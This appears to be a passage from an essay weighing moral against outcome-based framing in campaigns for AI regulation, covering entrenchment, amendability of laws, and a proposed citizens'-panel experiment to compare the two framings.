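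The opposing argument is that moral language makes each side more entrenched. Most people with moral objections to AI say they would keep them even if AI proved beneficial, which leaves little room for compromise. Field observes that online debate about existential risk is becoming tribal, with people calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". But neither observation shows that moral language caused the division. People may use harsher words because they already disagree.

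Both arguments may be right. Moral language could help pass a law and then make it harder to amend, because supporters would see any change as a betrayal. That is a serious drawback in AI policy, where a new model can make a rule too weak or unnecessary within months. Campaigners could reduce the problem by writing a review date or a conditional commitment into the bill while they still need votes from people who doubt the danger.

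No study has compared outcome framing with moral framing in a real decision about AI policy. Researchers could give citizens' panels the same bill and the same evidence, then randomly assign some panels to discuss possible harms, probabilities and acceptable risks, and others to discuss what is right and whom to blame. They could then record whether opponents agreed on amendments, whether members contacted their representatives, and whether anyone changed position when new test results arrived six months later.
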